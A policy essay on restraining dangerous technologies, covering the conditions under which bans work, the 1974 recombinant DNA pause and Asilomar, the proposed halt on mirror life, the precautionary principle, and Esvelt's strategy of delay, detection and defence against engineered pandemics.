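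### When bans work

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, compares many attempts to restrict technologies and finds that bans can work when:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious
- few people want it
- there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. Sandberg drew these patterns from selected examples and did not measure how much each condition matters. All of the conditions applied to encryption in the 1990s, so that case cannot be used to determine which was decisive. Only some apply to nuclear weapons. Some governments want them badly and no single authority can enforce the rules, but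 making weapons material is much harder to hide than writing a program.

Blinding lasers are a useful test of enforcement because the equipment can be small. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, which came into force in 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross praised it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before anyone had used it in battle. The protocol does not restrict lasers for surgery or for measuring distance. No inspectorate searches for the weapons, but Sandberg finds that countries have largely supported the ban and show little interest in having them. Using the weapons would also be fairly obvious, since doctors could examine the victims. Low demand probably explains most of the success, so the case is weak evidence about whether a similar ban would hold against a weapon that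 armies badly wanted. Some countries have developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which may partly get around the ban.

Recreational drugs, by contrast, are hard to control because millions of people want them, the profits are high, and a small hidden laboratory can make many of them. Despite decades of policing in many countries, production and use remain widespread. Sandberg notes that the bans sharply reduced scientific research on the drugs, while criminals kept finding new ways to make and smuggle them. Researchers need funding and permission, so they are much easier to stop than people who are already breaking the law. Bans may still have kept drug use lower than it would have been under legal sale, but Sandberg's comparison does not measure this.

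A technology with no chokepoint of its own may depend on something that has one. Online gambling runs on software that anyone can copy, but customers need a way to pay. In 2006 the United States barred banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. People found ways around the law, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of an online gambling market aimed at Americans.

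"None of the bans have been watertight," Sandberg concludes. How much that matters depends on the harm from each failure. A gambling law may still achieve most of its purpose if a few people get around it. But one leaked copy can defeat a ban on software, and one successful nuclear attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

### Blocking uses nobody has foreseen

A chokepoint is especially valuable when a technology is deeply opaque. An inspector guarding plutonium does not need to know whether a thief wants it for a missile, a bomb in a lorry or a device nobody has designed yet, because all of these weapons require it. Similarly, in Müller's example of differential privacy, the added noise limits what an attacker can learn about any individual, whatever method the attacker uses.

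Without a chokepoint, the authorities have to recognise each harmful use separately. Drug laws that list forbidden substances run into this problem when chemists alter a molecule slightly to make a drug that is not on the list. Legislators can widen the definition, but they then risk banning useful compounds. Laws that restrict information have the same difficulty. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a 1995 American bill that originally would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. This protected chemistry teachers and ordinary publishers, but it meant the authorities had to establish what each person intended.

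A chokepoint also has to cover routes that nobody has foreseen. Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single point of control, which one technical advance can weaken. They are arguing against similar restrictions on AI, but the centrifuge partly illustrates their point in nuclear history. With centrifuges, bomb-makers still needed enriched uranium, but they no longer needed an enormous plant to make it. Sandberg thinks people were lucky that nuclear weapons require rare material at all. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that they don't.

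Regulators also cannot foresee every benefit that a chokepoint will block. Controls on bomb material did not stop nuclear power because most power stations run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb. Encryption cannot be separated this way, since the same code can protect a bank and a drug dealer. In 1993 few people had bought anything online, and officials weighing the loss of wiretaps could not have measured what strong encryption would later be worth to shops and banks. Enforceable controls would have restricted those uses too, and officials might never have learned how valuable they could have been.

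## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: restraint before any harm has occurred

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments that had not hurt anyone. They had no legal authority and no evidence of danger, but they argued that the experiments might be dangerous. In December 2024 a larger group called for something close to a permanent ban on building "mirror life", a kind of organism that does not yet exist.

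### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could put it into a bacterium, which copied the new DNA each time it divided. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, which Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes as perhaps the best-understood species in the world. But strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A new gene might therefore escape from a laboratory and spread in ways nobody could predict.

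Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked for a halt to two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year to reconsider the pause.

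Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. The claim that everyone observed it can only refer to laboratories whose work outsiders could see. The moratorium was easier to maintain because few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the people in them knew one another and depended on the same public funders.

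### Containment matched to a guess

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk "as closely as possible" (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

The statement set out four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. High-risk work required airlocks, showers on the way out and treatment of all waste. A few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs, were to wait because no existing laboratory seemed safe enough.

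The participants put more trust in biology than in airlocks. They wanted researchers to use bacteria too feeble to live outside the laboratory. The two kinds of barrier work together, because a disaster requires several things to go wrong:

*P(disaster) = P(escape) × P(survival outside) × P(disaster if it survives).*

If one experiment in 1,000 ends in an accident that releases a million bacteria, and each has a one-in-100-million chance of surviving, then about one accident in 100 leaves a survivor, or one experiment in 100,000. Nobody knew the last term in the formula, which was what a surviving bacterium with foreign genes might do. Containment reduced the total risk without anyone having to find out first. But it only worked if the bacteria really were unlikely to survive, so Berg and colleagues insisted on rigorous tests of the weakened strains.

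They also expected their first estimates to be wrong. They wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as evidence came in, and they listed unanswered questions, such as whether foreign DNA would help or hinder a bacterium in the wild.

### How the rules loosened

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into rules for the researchers it funded. Some people thought the rules were too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier work there for several months while a panel of residents studied it.

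The evidence was reassuring. In 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it received by accident. NIH scientists then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, inside a high-containment laboratory, and giving the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not catch the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary good laboratory practice.

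The pause gave biologists time to design containment, which let them test the danger without much risk. The results gave regulators a reason to loosen the rules.

The rules hindered some research while they were in force. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the gene for human insulin had to fly to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because it had no suitable high-containment laboratory at home. Contamination spoiled the work, and the team came back with a rat gene instead. A rival group working with Genentech had assembled its insulin genes chemically, which spared it the strictest requirements, and it succeeded first. Human insulin from bacteria reached patients in 1982, so the delay was probably short, though nobody knows what research smaller laboratories gave up.

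### What Asilomar left out

The conference dealt with accidents. Its statement does not mention deliberate misuse of the new methods, and the organisers had intentionally kept biological weapons off the agenda. Every safeguard they proposed assumed that the scientist using it wanted it to work, but someone who intends to cause an outbreak would not choose a strain weakened for safety.

A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month later, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and sent scientists to Asilomar, but at about the same time it was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that applied the new genetics to weapons. Defectors later described efforts to make disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to what the 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do.

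Scientists have disputed whether Asilomar was necessary. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but came to think the alarm was a mistake, because it burdened research for years over a danger that never appeared. Paul Berg, who led both the 1974 committee and the conference, agreed in 2008 that countless experiments had gone ahead with no known harm to public health. But he still defended the meeting, partly because it had won public trust by showing that scientists would discuss risks openly.

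Watson seems right about most of the work the rules covered. But the safe record comes mainly from people who meant no harm and used ordinary laboratory strains, so it is poor evidence about the most dangerous experiments or about people with worse intentions.

### Life in the mirror

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life overwhelmingly uses one form of each, building proteins from "left-handed" units and DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, which would have to reverse all its molecules at once, but scientists might one day make one.

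According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), a warning about mirror organisms appeared in 1992, but public funders continued to treat them as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), thirty-eight scientists then called for a halt, arguing that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants while escaping many of their defences. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may not fit the receptor that should detect it. In experiments, mirror proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies. Ordinary bacteria get through small breaks in the skin and gut all the time, and healthy immune systems clear them,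 but mirror bacteria that got in the same way might keep growing. They might also spread through soil and water, because the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them.

The group described its analysis as uncertain, and most members had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Their warning is more credible because some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day and were arguing against their own research.

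They recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror organisms and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted limits on a few key components, so that anyone who tried to make such an organism would face several hard and expensive steps. They asked for no new restrictions on mirror molecules themselves, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

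### Why nobody could count on a response

A response to mirror bacteria might fail at the first step because current surveillance detects only molecules of the natural form. Experts made this point at a meeting chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser and summarised in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025).

Deploying a remedy looks even harder. Doctors might treat some patients, and plant breeders might protect some crops, but nobody could treat every forest, river and wild animal. Adamala and colleagues conclude that remedies could prevent only a fraction of the harm while the bacteria kept spreading and evolving. If they are right, the damage would be irreversible, as igniting the atmosphere would have been.

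Asilomar's solution does not work well here either. Scientists could design mirror bacteria to depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but Adamala and colleagues point out that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that someone else could remove it deliberately. The ability to build the organism would also spread, whatever precautions the first builders took. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) adds that there are few reliable early warnings, so a government that planned to tighten its rules as the danger grew might not learn of the danger until the first organism existed.

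### Doubts about the danger

Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. The participants at the British meeting noted that reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but might also stop it from invading cells or causing disease in the usual ways. They did not know which effect would be stronger. Certain sugars that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones vary in handedness between species, so some defences may cope with either form.

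The British experts thought that some existing antibiotics could treat an infection, but Ireland reports that later computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested that few would work. The simulation results should carry limited weight until someone checks them in a laboratory. Even a drug that cured patients would not remove mirror bacteria from the ocean.

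The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records similar disagreement at a workshop in September 2025. Some speakers thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from ever making a self-copying mirror cell, and one considered it too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk. Estimates of how long it might take before such a cell is possible generally range from 10 to 30 years.

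Others object to who is raising the alarm. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that public agencies paid for much of the early research on mirror life, while philanthropies concerned with human extinction have backed much of the recent work on its risks. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that one of them, Open Philanthropy, began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including mirror life, in 2019. Such funders may well choose to study the most frightening possibilities, which is a reason for people with no stake in the answer to check the biology.

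### What institutions have done since the warning

*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be building a mirror organism. At a 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for international "red lines" well before the technology becomes feasible.

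Several American funders have said they will not pay for such work, including Renaissance Philanthropy, which published its refusal in November 2025. Britain has moved more cautiously. Its main public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) lists the subject among longer-term risks to watch.

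These steps rely heavily on goodwill. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed a moratorium even on research aimed directly at creating mirror life. The law professor Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that nobody could enforce the moratorium UNESCO's committee wanted. Conditions on grants are one of the few strong controls, and they weaken when private money replaces public money. Charo also recalled He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who implanted gene-edited embryos in women despite wide agreement that nobody should yet do so.

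Kalra and colleagues want the United States to commit publicly to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects a rival of trying, and to work with China on shared assessments of the risk. They fear that secrecy would start a race to develop mirror life. A government would find this advice hard to follow in a crisis, but it would have little reason to want a mirror organism, which would threaten the country that built it as much as any other.

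### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's charge

Both episodes are examples of precaution, and its defenders usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which has many versions. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which few people object to, holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures. Strong versions require regulators to stop any activity that might do serious harm until its supporters prove it safe.

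The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong form of the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Wildavsky had complained that such caution sacrificed too much. Sunstein argues that the strong form gives no guidance at all, because every choice carries some risk of serious harm. In 1975 it would have forbidden gene-splicing experiments, since they might have released a new disease. It would also have forbidden a ban, since a ban might have deprived people with diabetes of better insulin, and it would have forbidden doing nothing. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They fear a vivid new technology more than a familiar disease, and losing what they have more than missing a gain.

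This is a convincing objection to the strong form of the principle, and defenders have mostly replied by proposing narrower versions. Sunstein proposed one too, in which regulators would give special attention to the worst outcomes when nobody can assign probabilities to them, while still weighing the downsides of precautions. Taleb's version applies only to ruin that can spread through a whole system.

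In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge that the principle leads to paralysis. He argues that anyone who applies it must state how bad the harm has to be, how much evidence is enough and what remedy follows, and must then apply the same standard to the remedy. If the standard is a scientifically plausible threat to much of life on Earth, mirror bacteria may meet it, but going without them does not. The principle would then forbid creating mirror bacteria and permit going without them. The result depends heavily on where people set the threshold, which Steel's rule does not specify.

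Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, proposed in 2006 that people should act to avoid the worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and could face an unacceptable outcome if they took it. The threat must also be realistic, which excludes invented catastrophes.

Gardiner's conditions separate the two cases fairly well. In 1974 nobody had reliable probabilities, but the possible gains from gene-splicing were enormous, so a permanent ban would not have met the conditions. The biologists chose a short pause and graded containment. The gains from mirror bacteria look small. Adamala and colleagues argue that chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means, although the British experts noted that chemists cannot yet make some promising ones in quantity. The critics' best argument is that the threat may not be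 realistic, as Gardiner requires, which is why the doubts about immune systems matter so much.

National habits also affect the choice. Charo observed that Americans tend to allow a technology until someone justifies banning it, while Europeans prefer to assess the risks first. When a technology's dangers are hard to foresee, this starting assumption can decide the outcome, because neither side may be able to prove its case.

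### What evidence could show that restraint was right

If people hold back and nothing bad happens, the danger may have been real and the restraint successful, or there may never have been a danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty exact:

*new odds of danger = old odds × P(no harm if dangerous) ÷ P(no harm if safe).*

When restraint is complete, the absence of harm is certain whether or not the technology is dangerous, so it does not change the odds that the technology is dangerous. Fifty years without a mirror organism would provide no evidence of how dangerous one would be.

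Evidence about the danger starts to accumulate when people relax the restraint. Suppose a biologist in 1975 thought gene-splicing was equally likely to be safe or to carry a 1 percent chance of starting an outbreak per 1,000 experiments. After a million experiments without an outbreak, the odds of danger would have fallen from even to about one in 23,000. This is roughly how biologists learned that most gene-splicing was safe. It does not make the pause a mistake, because they did not have this evidence in 1974 and could collect it fairly safely only because they had first worked out how to contain a bad result.

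Nobody can safely test the dangers of mirror life by relaxing a ban in small steps and watching for outbreaks. Researchers can still test parts of the argument for a ban, for instance by exposing immune cells to harmless mirror molecules. A strong response would weaken the case for a ban, while no response would strengthen it. Fady's organisation has listed such questions, all of which researchers can study without taking steps towards building a mirror organism. But these tests cannot show how a whole organism would behave in a body or an ecosystem, and the British experts concluded that many of the risks would become clear only if mirror life were created.

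In the debate over editing human embryos, the organisers of a 2015 summit proposed waiting for a "societal consensus" that they never defined. Charo concluded that a moratorium needs criteria for ending it, because without them it is effectively a ban. The 1974 letter came close to meeting this standard because it promised a meeting within months. The anniversary statement on mirror life meets it only in part. It provides for lifting the restriction if research is convincing, but does not specify which results would be enough or who would judge them. Scientists could agree on the required results before running the tests, when nobody knows which side the findings will favour.

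## Engineered pandemics: how early detection would have to come

A virus built and released on purpose would be easier to fight than a mirror bacterium, because laboratories could read its genetic material with ordinary equipment and it could not spread without people to infect. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) combines prevention and response in one strategy against such a virus. The response can work only if someone notices the virus early, and a fast-spreading virus leaves very little time to do that.

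### Esvelt's strategy

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated that about 30,000 people had the training to make a virus from its published genetic sequence. In 2022 they would not have known which virus to make, because nobody had credibly identified one that would cause a new pandemic. Some publicly funded scientists were looking for such viruses in animals and wanted to publish a ranked list so that others could prepare. Esvelt fears that one person with such a list could start several pandemics at once.

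"Delay" is the preventive part of the strategy. Esvelt wants governments to stop funding the search for viruses that could cause pandemics, ban the relevant experiments through a treaty modelled on nuclear test bans, and make laboratories insure against catastrophic accidents. Every company that makes DNA would have to check its orders for dangerous sequences. "Detect" means reading all the genetic material in samples from travel hubs and looking for any fragment whose quantity keeps doubling. "Defend" means stopping infection with protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.

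Esvelt thinks that delay, detection and defence would each be insufficient alone. Delay is temporary, because well-funded groups can make their own DNA and laboratory methods get easier. A technique that once needed a leading laboratory typically reaches undergraduates within about five years. Threats of punishment may deter governments, but not people who want mass death. Detection provides only a warning. Defences take years to build, and protective equipment goes unused if nobody knows there is a virus, which could happen with one that spreads silently for years, as HIV did. Delay therefore gives people time to build the other two, and detection lets them know when to put the equipment on.

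Esvelt gives Aum Shinrikyo as an example of a group that threats would not deter. This Japanese cult had a trained virologist running its biological weapons programme, but its biological attacks failed and it killed people with nerve gas instead. Training and intent were not enough in the 1990s, though developing biological weapons has become easier since.

The strategy's least convincing claim is that science would lose almost nothing from delay. Researchers who look for dangerous animal viruses hope to have vaccines ready for them. Esvelt replies that most of these viruses would never have reached people, and he expects the search to kill a hundred times as many people as it saves. Nobody has data that could settle this. Delay also requires someone to recognise dangerous knowledge before it exists, which is the usual difficulty with an opaque technology. The strategy's other two parts largely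 avoid that difficulty.

### The arithmetic of spread

If infections double every *d* days, one infection becomes

*2^(t/d)*

after *t* days. With a three-day doubling time, a delay of 30 days allows ten doublings and multiplies infections about 1,000-fold. After 100 days the formula gives nearly 11 billion infections, more than the number of people alive. With a seven-day doubling time, 30 days multiplies infections only about 20-fold, and 100 days gives about 20,000.

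An attacker could also skip the early doublings. If cases double every three days, a release that infected 1,000 people at several airports would put the outbreak 30 days ahead of one that started with a single patient.

Real epidemics slow down. Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each patient infects. If *R* is 3 and each round of infection takes five days, infections double about every three days. As people recover and become immune, fewer are left to infect, so *R* falls, and growth stops when about two-thirds of the population is immune. Growth often slows before that because a patient's friends tend to know one another, so many of them have already been infected. People also stay at home when their neighbours fall ill, and governments close schools and offices. Halving risky contacts lowers *R* from 3 to 1.5 and lengthens the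 doubling time to between eight and nine days. If *R* falls below 1, the outbreak shrinks.

The formula therefore gives an absurd forecast for day 100, though it is fairly accurate at the start, when almost nobody is immune. Immunity later slows the spread, but people mostly gain it by catching the virus. People can slow the spread much earlier by changing their behaviour, but only if they know there is something to avoid.

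### A vaccine in 100 days

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna finalised the design of its vaccine two days later, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Most of the 326 days went on testing and manufacturing, and almost none on design.

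In 2021 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, backed a 100-day goal, now called the 100 Days Mission. GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders, describes it as a promise to develop tests, treatments and vaccines and make them available within that time. Esvelt counts the 100 days from the day scientists sequence the pathogen's genome, while the Medicines Patent Pool's *Ensuring Global Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) counts from the declaration of an international emergency. For COVID-19 that declaration came 19 days after the genome sequence, long enough for a virus that doubles every three days to multiply 80-fold.

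Esvelt argues that even 100 days would be too slow. By his count, the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the United States, and perhaps half of Europe, 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced it in November 2021. A virus released in several airports would spread faster. A skilled attacker might also alter a virus to resist known vaccines and drugs, and some natural viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

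But the first year of COVID-19 shows that a late vaccine can still be very valuable. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8 million COVID-19 deaths. Lockdowns and caution had held the virus back in 2020, so most people had not yet caught it when the vaccines arrived. Omicron, by contrast, spread through countries that had dropped many of their restrictions. Even with a 100-day vaccine, then, something else has to slow the virus until the vaccine arrives.

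The latest monitoring report, from January 2026, concluded that the 100-day goal is not possible in many areas, according to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*. Investment is falling, and research relies heavily on a few funders. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) adds that outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection. The secretariat, which tracks progress towards the goal, operates only until March 2027.

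### Looking for an unknown virus in sewage

Infected people shed viruses into sewage, often before they see a doctor. Most sewage monitoring uses PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but laboratories must choose beforehand which germ to look for. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of everything in the sample. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) finds that only a small subset of American programmes use such broad methods to look for unexpected threats.

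Esvelt's idea makes good use of metagenomic sequencing because it does not require anyone to know what a dangerous virus looks like. A pandemic virus has to multiply, so its fragments should become exponentially more common. Esvelt's claim that such a system could detect every biological threat that spreads this way is too strong, because it would miss mirror bacteria, and ordinary viruses can be very hard to find among everything else in a sewer.

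In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues measured how hard it is to detect viruses by sequencing the genetic material in sewage. They combined 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each virus. In a week when 1 percent of people caught COVID-19, its virus would account for between one in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion of the genetic fragments sequenced, depending on the study. Influenza often did not show up at all.

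The team then calculated the cost of collecting 100 fragments of a COVID-like virus, which they treated as enough to notice it. One site would have to spend between $144,000 and $11.8 million a year to do this before 1 percent of local people had caught the virus, and between $2 million and more than $1 billion a year to do it before 0.01 percent had. The ranges are wide because sewers and laboratory methods differ. Laboratories can cut the cost of the earlier warning to between $69,000 and $287,000 by using molecular bait to pull out particular viruses, but they have to choose the bait in advance, so the saving may not apply to an unknown virus.

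The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that began at MIT, reported in 2025 that sequencing a billion pairs of reads cost under $1,000, an eighth of its figure from two years earlier. A note in the project's announcement said that, with a $3 million grant for a year of large-scale sequencing, it expected to flag a virus that behaves like influenza before about 2 percent of people in the monitored areas had caught it. The project's older paper *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing* estimated that about $1.5 million a year would be enough to flag an engineered virus that sheds like COVID-19 before 0.2 percent of people had caught it.

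Testing at airports may give an earlier warning. In a 2025 proposal, the American think tank IFP estimated that sequencing nasal swabs from travellers at 20 American airports would reveal a new respiratory virus before 0.015 percent of air travellers had caught it, for $44 million a year. Testing sewage from aircraft at six airports would do so before 0.04 percent had caught it, for $10 million. These figures come from simulations, and people who want to build such systems produced most of the estimates. The estimates also cover only monitored places or travellers, so a virus could infect far more people in an unmonitored city before the first alarm.

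The response-time condition shows what these percentages are worth. Suppose a country considers it unacceptable for 10 percent of its people to catch the virus. The response window is then

*d × log₂(10 percent ÷ share infected at detection),*

where *d* is the doubling time. The table gives the result in days.

| Share infected at detection | Doubling every 3 days | Every 7 days | Every 10 days |
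|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| 1 percent | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| 0.2 percent | 17 | 40 | 56 |
| 0.04 percent | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| 0.01 percent | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The window reaches 100 days only for the slowest virus and the earliest detection, and even then no time remains to vaccinate anyone once a 100-day vaccine is ready. If infections double every seven days, the virus would have to be detected when about five people in a million had caught it for the vaccine to arrive in time. If they double every three days, it would have to be detected before the first infection. No sensor can do that, so better detection cannot make a plan that relies on vaccines alone work. But moving from the second column to the last adds 70 days to the window in the bottom row, and anything that slows the virus from the first day lengthens the window in the same way.

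### From a strange fragment to a decision

Laboratories need time to process a sample. SecureBio (2026) reports that CASPER, an American network that sequences sewage without choosing targets in advance, took at least seven days from collecting a sample to notifying a health official. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows fivefold in that time. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded and which now runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory's work, sees a way to cut the delay to five days, or to three with heavy investment.

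Early results are encouraging. CASPER detected a single case of measles in sewage from more than a million people, and it had found measles 21 times by March 2026. SecureBio cautions that nobody knows how many cases it missed. Lungfish (2026), a related research project, found measles in sewage from two states in 2025 before anyone had reported a case there. According to CBS News, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found new COVID-19 variants in aircraft sewage three weeks before they were detected in city sewage. But scientists already know how to recognise measles and COVID-19, so these results do not show how quickly they would recognise a new virus.

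Nobody can know in advance which kind of sample would reveal a new virus soonest. In *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, O'Connor (2026) compared airport air, aircraft sewage and travellers' swabs. Influenza results from the three sources tended to rise and fall together, but COVID-19 results did not. A system for detecting unknown threats would therefore probably need several kinds of sample.

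After the laboratory finishes, someone has to decide what the result means. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines that sewage from three big cities contains a respiratory virus that differs by 15 percent from any known influenza. The data are ready within 24 hours, but they could reflect laboratory contamination, harmless noise or the next pandemic. The centre asks who would interpret them, what result would trigger which response, and who would have the authority to act. People argued for four years over the early clue about Vioxx, and officials facing an unfamiliar genetic fragment might not have any sick patients to point to. Closing airports over a false alarm would be very expensive.

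False alarms look manageable so far. When the Nucleic Acid Observatory ran its search for engineered viruses on 35 billion read pairs, it got 14 alerts. Reviewers could quickly dismiss 13, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. But the search detects only signs of engineering, so it might miss a natural virus that someone released deliberately.

Money is a more immediate problem. Adalja and colleagues report that the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, enough to monitor about 1,500 sites covering 45 percent of Americans. The agency received $155 million for 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. IFP's entire system for detecting unknown germs would cost up to $100 million a year. Britain is spending an extra £3 million to expand its programme, according to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026).

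### Blocking infection without knowing the virus

A good respirator filters out an unknown virus as well as a familiar one. Esvelt would give respirators first to the workers who provide food, water, power, policing and health care, because a society could survive a very deadly pandemic if they kept working. These workers make up just over 10 percent of the US population. Esvelt estimates that a stockpile for a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 a person.

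The equipment has to work against very contagious diseases. Someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units. A battery-powered respirator with a high-grade filter would let one to six of these through if worn correctly. People would also have to wear it all day, and existing models are bulky. In 2022 Esvelt thought that a cheap, comfortable version was feasible but that nobody had developed one yet.

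Cleaner air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Ventilation and filters remove germs from a room, and ultraviolet lamps kill them. Ordinary germicidal light damages skin and eyes, so installers have to point it at the ceiling. Light with a wavelength between 200 and 230 nanometres hardly penetrates the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye. At 222 nanometres, a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90 percent of germs, and twice that dose would kill about 99 percent.

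The safe lifetime exposure to this light is less certain. Esvelt cites daily limits of 23 and 478 millijoules per square centimetre from two expert bodies. The lamps can also produce ozone, which irritates the lungs. In 2022 they cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, and nobody had tested whether they reduced infections among people. The lamps would also give less protection to two people talking at close range, because breath passes between them within about a second.

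If the lamps and filters work, they would do more to limit an epidemic than a faster vaccine would. For a virus with an *R* of 3, cleaner air and respirators that prevented half of all infections would lengthen the doubling time from about three days to between eight and nine. Halving people's contacts would have the same effect, but cleaner air and respirators would work from the first day, before anyone had noticed the virus. If they prevented more than two-thirds of infections, the epidemic would never start.

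Wildavsky would have liked this kind of measure, because it helps even if the prediction behind it is wrong. Common infections cost the American economy an estimated $300 billion in 2017, so employers might pay for clean air to reduce sick leave. The main limit is that lamps and respirators work only against airborne germs, so they would not stop a silent virus that spread through sex or blood, as HIV does. In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a follow-up to Esvelt's strategy, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues keep protective equipment and healthy buildings in the plan but add rapid medical research to find cures.

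### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies, which can limit access to dangerous sequences by screening orders. Software compares each order with a database of these sequences, and staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for any flagged order. Most customers never notice the screening. Esvelt estimates that universal screening could cut the number of people with unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

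In 2022 screening of DNA orders was far from universal. Members of an industry group screened orders at their own expense, while competitors avoided that cost. Esvelt found it easy to identify companies outside the group. American rules issued in 2024 applied only to researchers with federal funding, and in May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise them. Laboratories can also avoid supplier screening by buying benchtop machines that make DNA. Esvelt wants governments to require these machines to do their own screening. AI models that could help with the laboratory work raise a separate question about who should have access to them.

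DNA is a weaker chokepoint than enriched uranium because it has many suppliers and their machines keep getting cheaper. Screening would stop many individuals, but not a government or a well-funded group.

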